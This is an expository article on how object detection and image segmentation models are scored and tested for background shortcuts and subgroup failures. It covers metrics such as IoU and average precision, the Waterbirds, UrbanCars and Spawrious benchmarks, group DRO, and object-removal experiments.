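# Testing object detection and image segmentation for spurious correlations and subgroup failures

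## How detection and segmentation are scored, and how a bias can hide in the score

Object detection and image segmentation are computer vision tasks in which a program must identify what an image contains and where it is. Image classification is simpler because the program gives the whole picture one label, such as "cow", that is either right or wrong. Self-driving cars need detectors to find pedestrians, and radiologists can use segmentation to outline tumours. These models learn from images labelled by hand, and they can pick up patterns that have little to do with the objects themselves, such as the grass under a cow or a metal marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays. They can also work well for some kinds of people or scenes and badly for others. Testing for these faults has to start from a score, and scores for detection and segmentation are more complicated than a percentage of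 right answers.

A detector returns a list of entries, each with a rectangle (the bounding box), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so two cows standing side by side merge into a single "cow" region. Instance segmentation gives each cow its own mask, the set of pixels that the cow covers, usually with a class and a confidence score. These tasks, whose outputs refer to places in the image, are together called "dense prediction".

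Many tests for bias take their photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context). To collect everyday scenes rather than portraits of single objects, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) searched the photo site Flickr for pairs of objects. A search for "dog + car" returns cluttered scenes, whereas a search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs. The dataset has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 categories, 80 of which have outlines in the 2014 release. An average image has 7.7 labelled objects, against 3.0 in ImageNet and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, two earlier datasets. Eight crowd workers listed the categories in each image and eight marked the individual objects. One worker then drew each outline, and others voted on whether to keep it.

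COCO is still a standard benchmark. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compares two detectors on its 2017 validation set, which has 5,000 images and about 37,000 annotations. Two later re-annotations, also mentioned in the paper, contain 41,000 and 47,000. The "ground truth" that a detector has to match is therefore one team's labelling, and it is incomplete.

### Measuring overlap

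A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so detections are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area that prediction and truth share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted sideways by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. This prediction counts as a correct detection if the minimum IoU is set at 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as a false alarm and the object counts as missed.

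Medical imaging more often uses the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The shifted box scores 16,000/20,000 = 0.80. For a single object, Dice is IoU on another scale (Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)), so the two rank predictions identically. Neither score reflects the shape of the error. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue by a consortium of 62 experts, shows two predictions that have identical Dice scores even though their outlines follow the true boundary quite differently.

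The standard metric for semantic segmentation is mean IoU, the average of the IoUs for each class. Each class's IoU is commonly computed by pooling the pixels of the whole test set, which gives large objects more weight and can hide failures on small ones. Suppose a test set holds one cow of 90,000 pixels and nine distant cows of 1,000 pixels each, and a model outlines the large cow perfectly but misses the other nine. The pooled IoU for "cow" is still 90,000/99,000, or 0.91.

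### From a list of boxes to average precision

Researchers mostly compare detectors by average precision (AP). Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, complained that AP is difficult to understand properly and that online explanations of it are inconsistent.

For each class, the evaluation program sorts all the predicted boxes in the test set from highest to lowest confidence. It goes down the list and pairs each box with the true object it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches the threshold and the object isn't already paired. Paired boxes count as true positives, and the rest count as false positives. At any point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of all true objects that have been paired so far.

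Suppose a test set has four cows and the detector returns five "cow" boxes, with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The third and fifth match nothing. After the first two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four, both are 0.75. After the fifth, precision drops to 0.6 and recall stays at 0.75. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. At each level of recall, COCO's method uses the best precision at that recall or any higher one, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *ObjectDetectionAvgPrecisionRecall*. The curve is therefore at 1 for the first half of the recall range, 0.75 for the next quarter, and 0 for the last quarter, because no box matches the fourth cow. The area is 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69.

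COCO's main score repeats this calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then averages over thresholds and classes. (Many papers call the average over classes mAP; AP50 and AP75 are the scores at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75.) The earlier shifted box passes at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and fails at the other six, so a detector that returned only that box, on a test set with only that object, would score 0.4. Average recall (AR) does not penalize false alarms. It is the highest recall a detector reaches when limited to 1, 10 or 100 boxes per image, again averaged over thresholds and classes.

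AP has some odd properties that matter when the aim is to find a bias rather than rank models. The fifth box in the example is wrong but does not lower AP, because it ranks below the last hit. Detectors return many such boxes, and the total on COCO's 5,000 validation images often passes 100,000, according to Theodoridis and colleagues. Anyone who uses a detector in practice has to pick a confidence threshold and discard the boxes below it. Computing AP doesn't involve this step, because AP depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all five confidences in the cow example leaves AP at 0.69, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would then report no cows. Similarly, if a detector halved every confidence in images of one group of people, AP for that group scored alone would not change, but the detector could miss everyone in the group once a threshold is applied.

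Classification tests also rely on counts of true negatives, which detection lacks because the places without an object can't all be listed. COCO's evaluation code has a related gap. The *Microsoft COCO Toolbox* sets precision and recall to −1 when a class has no true objects, so a set of images without surfboards gets no surfboard score, however many surfboards the detector falsely reports. Some newer models return boxes without the confidence scores that AP needs to rank them. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) counted errors by type instead.

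### Four ways to be wrong

A dense prediction can fail in four basic ways. The model can miss an object, find it but assign the wrong class, assign the right class but misplace the box or outline, or detect an object where there is none.

Two hypothetical detectors are run on a road scene with 100 objects. The first finds 80, misses 20 and draws 20 more boxes where there is no object. The second draws an accurate box around all 100 but labels 20 of the pedestrians as cyclists. Counted over all classes together, both have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.8, but a car that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists alike would be much safer with the second.

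*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a toolbox that separates such cases. A predicted box that overlaps an object of another class with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a classification error. A box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, and a box whose IoU with every object is at most 0.1 is a background error. True objects that no classification or localisation error accounts for are misses. Two further types cover boxes with both the wrong class and poor localisation, and duplicate boxes on one object. To measure how much each type lowers AP, the toolbox corrects every error of that type, recomputes AP and records the gain. The gains do not add up to the total AP lost, because fixing two types together raises AP by more than the sum of their separate gains.

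One of their comparisons shows how an average can hide changes in the kinds of error a model makes. It compares Mask R-CNN, a widely used instance segmentation model, with a variant that adjusts the confidence of each mask according to how well the model predicts the mask will fit. AP50 on COCO was almost the same, at 58.1 for the original and 58.3 for the variant. But the variant lost fewer points to misplaced outlines (7.8, down from 9.3) and more to wrong classes (3.6, up from 3.1), detections where there was no object (5.1, up from 4.5) and missed objects (7.8, up from 7.5). Whether the variant is an improvement therefore depends on what the masks are for.

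The IoU threshold also affects how much each type of error lowers the score. With Mask R-CNN's boxes on COCO, wrong classes lower it by 3.3 points at a threshold of 0.5, and misplaced boxes by 6.2. At 0.9, the figures are 0.2 and 55.1. COCO's headline figure averages over that whole range, so it mostly rewards tight boxes, and a bias that makes a detector misclassify objects will barely affect it. Averaging over classes can also hide errors. *LFA* (2026), a paper on detecting a car's perception failures while it drives, gave up frame-level mAP as its signal of error because it can mask individual missed objects.

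Sorting errors by type has limits. Some "inventions" are real objects that nobody labelled. Of the 100 most confident background errors that Bolya and colleagues examined, 50 were due to bad annotations. The type of an error also doesn't reveal its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced missed objects through the internal stages of detectors and found that the errors TIDE labels as localisation errors came mainly from the part that assigns classes. The counts also depend on a confidence cut-off. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) kept every box with a confidence of 0.10 or more to collect as many candidate errors as possible, and a clinic would presumably use a higher cut-off.

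Even a full breakdown does not show whether two models fail on the same objects. Theodoridis and colleagues compared two versions of Mask R-CNN object by object and found that the weaker one detected some objects that the stronger one missed. When they added noise to the images, a model missed many objects it had previously detected, but also detected a few it had previously missed. A net change in a score can therefore combine gains and losses that partly cancel out.

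### Shortcuts, and the legitimate use of context

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally by giving each training example a label *y* and an attribute *a*, such as "cow" and "grass". The two often occur together, but *a* also occurs with other labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error without accounting for *a*. If grass is easier to learn than cow, the model will tend to use grass, and it will then fail on cows at the beach and on other objects in a meadow.

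A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model learns to use it, and good results on an ordinary test set cannot show whether it has. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes to other corners. It had learned to classify by position, which gave the same answers as classifying by shape as long as the test images shared the training layout.

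In detection and segmentation, the suspected spurious cue is usually part of the context, meaning everything in the image other than the object itself, such as the background and neighbouring objects. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, defines context more broadly and includes such things as the time of day. Context is often good evidence. A grey smear on a desk in front of a monitor is probably a keyboard. COCO, the dataset on which researchers now look for excessive use of context, was built to encourage models to use it. Lin and colleagues chose cluttered scenes partly because many small or ambiguous objects can only be identified from their surroundings.

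An object's surroundings hold a lot of evidence about what it is. Borji trained a classifier on only the area around each COCO object, out to twice the size of its box, and it named the missing object correctly 69.7% of the time. With the object alone, accuracy was 86.7%. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) used photographs of partly hidden groceries around one home to train a separate detector for each kind of place (cupboard, counter, refrigerator). They then chose a detector based on the predicted scene, and recall rose from 70.3% to 85.5%.

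A simpler method of theirs multiplies the detector's score for each possible label by how often that item occurs in that kind of place in the training data, then keeps the label with the highest product. Tomato soup makes up 25.8% of the items in the cupboard and 0% of those in the refrigerator. If somebody puts the soup in the refrigerator, its product is zero, so it loses to any label with a positive product, however clearly the can is visible. Test photographs from the same home would rarely reveal this fault. It is reasonable to expect a model to use context when the object's own pixels are ambiguous, but not to let context overrule them when they are clear. People seem to do roughly this. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in the expected setting but suffer much less than neural networks do when that setting is missing.

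An overall score can miss a detector's dependence on the background. Borji blanked out the backgrounds of COCO's validation images, left the objects in place, and ran several detectors on them. The overall AP of one detector, FCOS, rose slightly, from 42.8 to 43.6, but its AP on small objects fell from 26.5 to 22.1 and its AP on large objects rose from 54.5 to 58.7.

### Dependence on a cue and unequal service

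Whether a model depends on a cue that should not matter is a separate question from whether it performs worse on one subgroup than another. A subgroup is a subset of images, objects or people that share an attribute, such as night scenes or women, and are scored separately. Reinke and colleagues illustrate each problem with a cartoon. In one, an algorithm recognises blue triangles with an accuracy of 0.94 but works well only when an orange square is also present. In the other, an average hides the fact that the algorithm works much better for men than for women.

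Reliance on a spurious correlation and subgroup failure can each occur without the other. Suppose a detector reports a keyboard only if there is a monitor next to it, and is tested on 100 keyboards in homes and 100 in offices, with 90 of each beside a monitor. It finds 90 in each setting, so the two subgroups get identical scores even though every detection depends on a monitor. A pedestrian detector that uses nothing outside the person's outline can still score worse on one subgroup if the people in it happen to stand farther from the camera, because small objects are harder to detect, as the FCOS figures show. Changing the background would not help that subgroup. The first detector needs training images of keyboards without monitors, while the second needs more distant pedestrians in its training data, or sharper images.

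Researchers can test for dependence on a cue and unequal performance across subgroups together if they define the subgroups by the cue. They do this with Waterbirds, a classification benchmark of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, and report accuracy on the worst subgroup. A low score on the mismatched images does not prove that the model depends on the background, because those images may simply be harder. Borji pasted nine kinds of object into photographs where they did not belong. Averaged over four detectors, AP50 was 87.0 for bears and 6.3 for surfboards, but the surfboards also looked hard for people to recognize. Comparing a photograph with a copy that has one controlled change would settle the matter, because the same surfboard could be tested at the beach and in the street. Editing helps less with measuring unequal performance, which requires enough real examples from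 each subgroup and a score that can be calculated separately for each. AP is hard to separate this way because a false detection of a person where there is none belongs to no subgroup.

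## What image-classification benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Researchers developed most tests for shortcuts on image classifiers, and many tests for detection and segmentation borrow from these classification tests. The most widely used is Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2019) introduced it to test whether a classifier recognises a bird or only the scenery behind it.

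### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs along existing outlines and pasted onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as "waterbirds", and all other species as "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

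Bird type and background together define four groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A program that classified images by background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, but wrong on every waterbird on land. The benchmark's main score is therefore worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, which would be 0% for this program.

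Ordinary training encourages a model to behave like that program. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and training searches for the model parameters θ that make its average over all *n* training images as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an image and *y*ᵢ its label. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the images, so errors on them barely affect the average. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) averages the loss within each group *g*, which has *n*_g images, and minimises the largest of those averages:

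minimise over θ: max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 in the two large groups and 2.0 in the two small ones, while another has a loss of 0.2 in all four. Ordinary training would select the first model because its average loss is lower (0.15 versus 0.20). Group DRO would select the second because its highest group loss is lower (0.2 versus 2.0). In practice, group DRO gives each group a weight in the training objective and shifts weight towards groups with high loss as training proceeds.

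One practical difficulty with group DRO is that someone has to label the group of every training image. Another is that a large network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 rare ones, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost no loss for group DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large parameters.

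Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to training choices that have little effect on average accuracy. In one set of experiments with ordinary training, making 300 passes through the data instead of one raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 60.0%, while average accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.3%. A difference between two papers' worst-group scores may come from such choices.

### More cues, and no counterexamples

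*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues where Waterbirds has one. Each image shows a car in the centre, a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right, and a background behind both. The classifier must label the car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and second object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so for each type both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Car, background and second object each have two values, which gives eight groups.

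Li and colleagues argued that worst-group accuracy is too coarse a measure for this design, because it mostly reflects the groups in which both cues mislead. They also measured how much accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text on UrbanCars. None had trained on UrbanCars, so any shortcut came from their original training data. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet scored 86.4% (the highest of all 194), 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group, where chance is 50%. The number of parameters correlated with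 ImageNet accuracy (0.68) but hardly at all with the UrbanCars score (0.05). The amount of training data correlated more clearly with the UrbanCars score (0.41).

Both benchmarks include a few training images that contradict the cue, but one version of *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) includes none. *Spawrious* contains 152,064 pictures, made with an image generator, of four dog breeds in six settings. In the "one-to-one" version, most training images of each breed have that breed's usual background, and a small share have a background common to all breeds. In the "many-to-many" version, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In one split, all bulldogs and dachshunds in the training set are on beaches or in snow, and all labradors and corgis are in mountains or deserts. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The background narrows the answer to two breeds,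 so the model must learn something about the dogs to choose between them, but no training image shows that the background is unreliable.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used the same design for their Spurious Vehicles dataset. It has 4,096 generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. They also trained models on Waterbirds without its 240 mismatched images. The table gives the models' worst-group accuracies in percent.

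| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, no mismatched training images | Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| DFR (last layer retrained on balanced groups) | 90.7 | 15.1 | 39.1 | 9.2 |
| Chang and colleagues' method (full object masks) | 85.7 | 79.1 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| AutoBackSwap (learned object masks) | 93.0 | 92.2 | 64.3 | 87.2 |
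| CLIP, no task training | 31.5 | 31.5 | 79.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6 | 70.6 | 73.8 | – |

Group DRO and DFR help on ordinary Waterbirds because they give more weight to images in which the bird and background don't match. Without those images, bird and background match in every remaining group, and both methods do worse than ordinary training. The two methods that still work without them use masks to separate the object from its background. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, pastes the object onto other backgrounds during training. For Waterbirds, it needed coarse hand-made masks for 287 images, from which a small network learned to find the bird in the rest. Both methods therefore depend on something that can already locate the object reliably against any background, which is the ability being tested in a detector or segmenter.

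CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, does far worse on Waterbirds than on Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because its training data contained many images of dogs, and dog breeds are not strongly linked to particular backgrounds on the web. The labels may also matter, because "waterbird" describes where a bird lives, and a model that classifies images using only that word may rely on water in the image.

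### Whether the benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that these benchmarks often rank training methods quite differently, though the rankings should be similar if the benchmarks all measure resistance to spurious correlations. Across 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. In the published results the paper analysed, the best method on Waterbirds (DFR) was the second worst on NICO++. Results on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with those on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender.

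One proposal sets three criteria for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across the groups, since otherwise there is no failure to fix. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark's results should agree most with those of other benchmarks in which the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty.

To apply the last criterion they needed a measure of that difficulty, which they called *K*. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst test group:

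*K* = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

A high *K* means that discouraging the model from using the shortcut helps a lot. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.01 for ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures for studying backgrounds. Counting how often the cue and label coincide would not fully capture this effect, because a strong correlation does no harm if the model cannot easily detect the cue.

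ImageNetBG failed all three criteria. An ordinarily trained model did almost equally well on all its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. MultiNLI, a text benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, met the first two criteria but failed the third. Bell and colleagues attributed this failure to its reuse for a purpose its makers had not intended. Waterbirds passed. It tied for the highest score on the third criterion with Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues had made as a check, so some of Waterbirds' agreement with other benchmarks may come from that copy.

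The study gives a reason to trust Waterbirds over ImageNetBG when choosing how to train a classifier, but not when choosing how to train a detector, because all the benchmarks compared are classification tasks.

### When the object is small

The pasted birds and cars are large and easy to find. Objects in ImageNet photographs are also near the middle and fill about half the frame on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when the object is smaller or off-centre. They built a dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, by cutting the object out of each photograph and filling the hole with generated background. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another image.

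Changing the background reduced accuracy much more when the object was small. With the object in the centre and filling a quarter of the image, a classifier called ConvNeXt-Base was right 79.8% of the time on the original background and 67.4% on a random one, a drop of 12 points. With the object filling a sixteenth of the image, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.2%, a drop of 39 points. Shrinking an object makes it harder to recognise on any background, but here it also tripled the drop in accuracy from changing the background.

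The evidence on position is weaker. Fatima and colleagues concluded that models also rely more on the background when the object is far from the centre. Accuracy was usually lowest for small objects in the corner on random backgrounds. But for ConvNeXt-Base at the smallest object size, changing the background lowered accuracy by 35 points in the corner, which was less than in the centre. At the largest size, it lowered accuracy by 16 points in the corner and 12 in the centre. Moving the object off centre clearly reduces accuracy, but these figures do not show a consistent increase in reliance on the background.

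The small objects were sharp enough to recognise. Fatima and colleagues trained another classifier, ResNet-50, on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background. It then identified 54.6% of the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds, compared with 11.8% for the standard ResNet-50.

The dataset may also understate the problem, because each pasted object is a rectangle that includes some of its original background. When the researchers pasted only the outlined object, changing the background lowered ConvNeXt-Base's score by 25 points at the largest size, twice the drop with rectangles. They attributed the lower scores in this version to poor outlines of small, thin objects such as insects, but losing the original background could also have contributed.

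Detectors often have to handle scenes with small objects away from the centre. When Borji blanked out the backgrounds of images, the detector FCOS got worse on small objects and better on large ones, which suggests that it relies on background more for small objects. A benchmark with one large object in every image therefore tests background reliance where it is likely to be weakest.

### What does not carry over

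Waterbirds and its successors put each image in exactly one group, but an image with several objects can belong to more than one. For example, a park photograph might show three people, one on the pavement, one on the lawn and one in a boat on the pond, and two dogs, one on the lawn and one swimming. If groups are combinations of class and surroundings, two classes and three surroundings make six groups, and this photograph belongs to five of them. If dogs in the training data are usually on grass, the dog on the lawn is an aligned case and the swimming dog is a conflicting one, in the same image.

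Filing the whole photograph under "dog in water" would count any mistake about the person on the pavement against that group. Making a separate group for every possible combination does not work either, because images with exactly three people and two dogs could fall into 60 groups, most of them nearly empty. The natural solution is to group objects instead of images and measure, for example, the share of swimming dogs the detector finds. That works for missed objects but, as with AP, not for false alarms.

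Group DRO has the same problem during training. If the method gives this photograph more weight because of the swimming dog, it also gives more weight to the dog on the lawn, which reinforces the link between dogs and grass. Weighting each object separately avoids this, but a detector's loss also penalizes boxes drawn where there is no object, and someone has to decide which group those penalties belong to.

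In a classification benchmark, each answer is also either right or wrong. A classifier must choose a class even when its confidence is low, so the only mistake it can make on a waterbird in a forest is to label it "landbird". A detector could make any of the four basic errors, and if an unfamiliar background lowered its confidence, it could leave the bird out of its output entirely.

Roder and Schweighofer tested SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, as a classifier. They prompted it with both class names and chose the one whose mask covered the larger area. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 38.0%. The model may have outlined the birds accurately but named them wrongly, or it may have outlined the lake instead. The score can't distinguish these errors, but a segmentation version of Waterbirds can.

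Classification benchmarks also don't test whether a model can locate an object. A classifier that labels a photo of a gull over the sea "waterbird" gets full credit even if it used only the sea. A detector would have to put a box around the gull, so some background shortcuts that work in classification would fail. Having to locate objects might make detectors less dependent on the background than classifiers, but it also allows errors that classifiers cannot make, such as including the gull's reflection in the box. A poor score on Waterbirds does not show which effect is larger. UrbanCars does not test whether a model can find an object in a scene either, because the car is always in the centre.

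Every image in these benchmarks also contains the object to be classified. Waterbirds pictures always show a bird, for example, so "nothing there" is never the right answer. Lynch and colleagues write that a spurious feature becomes harmful when it alone triggers a prediction in the object's absence. Yet they removed generated images whose automatic captions did not mention a dog, and their Spawrious benchmark has no empty beaches on which to test for that harm. Fatima and colleagues did erase the object from photographs, and they estimated each class's dependence on background from how often a classifier still gave the original label. But the classifier had to choose one of ImageNet's classes, so it could not answer correctly. A detector can return an empty list, and it is important to test whether it does so when the object is absent.

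Finally, classification benchmarks provide little information about how objects in an image affect each other's recognition. Every UrbanCars image has a second object, but only as a cue. The benchmark can show that a cow changes the model's answer about a car, but it doesn't test whether the model still finds the cow when it stands next to a sedan. In detection, each object is both a target and part of the context for the others. COCO's 80 outlined classes form 6,320 ordered pairs in which one class could affect the detection of another. Editing a scene to test one object can also change the test for its neighbours. For example, replacing the pond in the park photograph with a car park would change the surroundings of both the swimming dog and the person in the boat.

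### A partial exception, and the case for keeping these tests

The wheat-head dataset in WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an early example of subgroup testing in object detection. The task is to draw boxes around the multiple heads of wheat in each photograph of a field. The groups are recording sessions at different places and times, and the test fields are in different parts of the world from the training fields. Researchers can use the dataset to check whether a detector works worse in some fields than in others.

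The wheat-head set avoids the problem of the park photograph because all the wheat in an image comes from the same session. It also has only one class, so the background can't be evidence for one class over another. Lynch and colleagues note that WILDS in general does not build in explicit spurious correlations between environments and labels. The wheat-head set is an early exception in that it tests for subgroup failure, but it does not test for the kind of shortcut that Waterbirds does.

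The classification benchmarks remain useful partly because they take little computing power and can be scored without anyone drawing boxes or outlines. Sarridis and colleagues evaluated all 194 models on one consumer graphics card. The benchmarks also allow precise control over the correlation. Roder and Schweighofer showed that group DRO depends on counterexamples just by deleting 240 training images, an experiment that would be very hard to set up with ordinary street photographs. Many detectors and segmenters are also built on networks that first learned to classify images, so a shortcut that appears in such a network is worth looking for in the finished model.

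Shared datasets and a standard score also make it possible to compare methods across years, but the comparisons need care. Ordinary training scored 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group in the 2019 paper and 74.9% in the 2026 one, although both used the same type of network. The names of the Spawrious splits can also mislead readers. Roder and Schweighofer found that the Spawrious paper and its official code differ on which many-to-many splits are easy, medium and hard, and they followed the code.

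## Removing one object to see whether the others are still segmented

An object-removal test measures how one object in an image affects the recognition of another. The tester erases one object from a photograph, fills the hole with plausible background and runs the same segmentation model on both versions. Suppose the model labels a sidewalk correctly in the original but labels it as road after the tester erases a parked car. The sidewalk's pixels are the same in both versions, so the new label must result from a change elsewhere in the image.

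### Erasing a car to test the road

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran this test on 140 categories from ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. To remove an object, they widened its hand-drawn mask slightly, deleted the pixels inside and used an inpainting network (a model that fills holes in pictures) to replace them with background. Inpainting works badly on large holes, so they removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, and only from 90 categories of distinct things such as cars and lamps. They didn't remove roads, skies or other large surfaces, but they still measured how removing objects affected the segmentation of those surfaces. This gives 90 × 139 = 12,510 ordered pairs of a removed category and another category whose segmentation could change.

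For each pair, the measure is the share of images in which the removal noticeably changes the other class's IoU:

share(*a*, *b*) = (images in which removing *b* changes the IoU of *a* by at least α) / (images that contain both)

The paper abbreviates this share to AR, which here does not stand for average recall. The share includes both improvements and declines in segmentation. Most were declines, but removing armchairs improved the segmentation of chairs and sofas, presumably because the model had one fewer similar object to confuse them with.

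Shetty and colleagues tested UperNet, which had a mean IoU of 0.377 on ADE20K. For most pairs of objects, removing one had little or no effect on the other, but for a few the effect was large. Removing a plant affected the pot in 50% of images, often because the model relabelled the empty pot as a bin. Removing a car affected the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. Shetty and colleagues considered the dependence on the plant harmless and the dependence on the car potentially catastrophic in a self-driving car. This is their own judgement and doesn't follow from the measure, since the percentage of images affected is higher for the plant and pot.

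They also ran a version of the test on image classifiers, using COCO. The computer mouse classifier had an average precision of 0.88. Yet in more than 90% of cases, it scored the image with the mouse erased higher than at least one copy that kept the mouse but lacked another object.

Shetty and colleagues then added edited images to the training set so that it included more roads without cars. They compared the model trained on this set with the original on edited images and on ordinary photographs, of which 258 had cars and 149 did not.

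| | Ordinary training | Training with removals |
|---|---|---|
| Road: largest share of images affected by removing any one class | 21% | 9% |
| Sidewalk: the same | 22% | 14% |
| Road IoU, photographs with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Road IoU, photographs without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk IoU, photographs with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sidewalk IoU, photographs without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Nobody edited the photographs, so inpainting cannot have caused the low scores on those without cars. Those scenes may be harder for other reasons, though. For example, a lane with no parked cars may also have no clear kerb. The retrained model scored 0.06 higher on sidewalks without cars and 0.02 lower on sidewalks with them, which suggests that the missing cars caused part of the original gap. The remaining gap of 0.19 could come from the model still depending on cars, from the scenes being harder, or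 from both.

Training on images with randomly chosen objects removed lowered mean IoU on ADE20K from 0.377 to 0.320, because many of the objects were beds, sofas and other things too large to fill in well. The best variant, which mostly removed classes that the model already segmented well and penalised it for still reporting the erased object, reached 0.385. In a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks, the edits lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.742 when the model trained on all 5,000 images, but raised it from 0.68 to 0.82 when it trained on the 3,300 images containing at least two of the three classes. It is odd that the model trained with edits did better with a third fewer images, so this experiment is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

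### An error that belongs to a pair

Many vision failures occur because the object itself is small, blurred or half hidden. A tester can label such objects "hard" and score them separately. That does not work for the sidewalk, which is easy to segment when the car is present and hard when the car is removed, even though the sidewalk's pixels are the same in both images. Sorting sidewalks by size or lighting would put both cases in the same group.

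The error applies to an ordered pair of objects. If removing a plant changes how a model segments its pot, removing the pot may or may not change how the model segments the plant. The objects don't need to touch. Shetty and colleagues found that removing a small object could change the labels of a distant region. The effect also occurs in object detection. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, a 2025 study of a harbour-seal detector, erasing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another seal in the same image.

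Removing objects from an image one at a time can show which neighbouring objects a model relies on. A tester can build a subgroup such as "sidewalks without cars", as Shetty and colleagues did with their photographs, but only after learning that cars are the neighbour to look for. Replacing the whole background, as *ContextShift* (2026) does, or adding an unusual object also tests context, but neither shows which of the original neighbours the model was using. Removal requires one edited copy of the image per object. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for driving scenes with Counter-nuScenes, a set of images in which each detected object is removed in turn.

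### Planting a bias and looking for it

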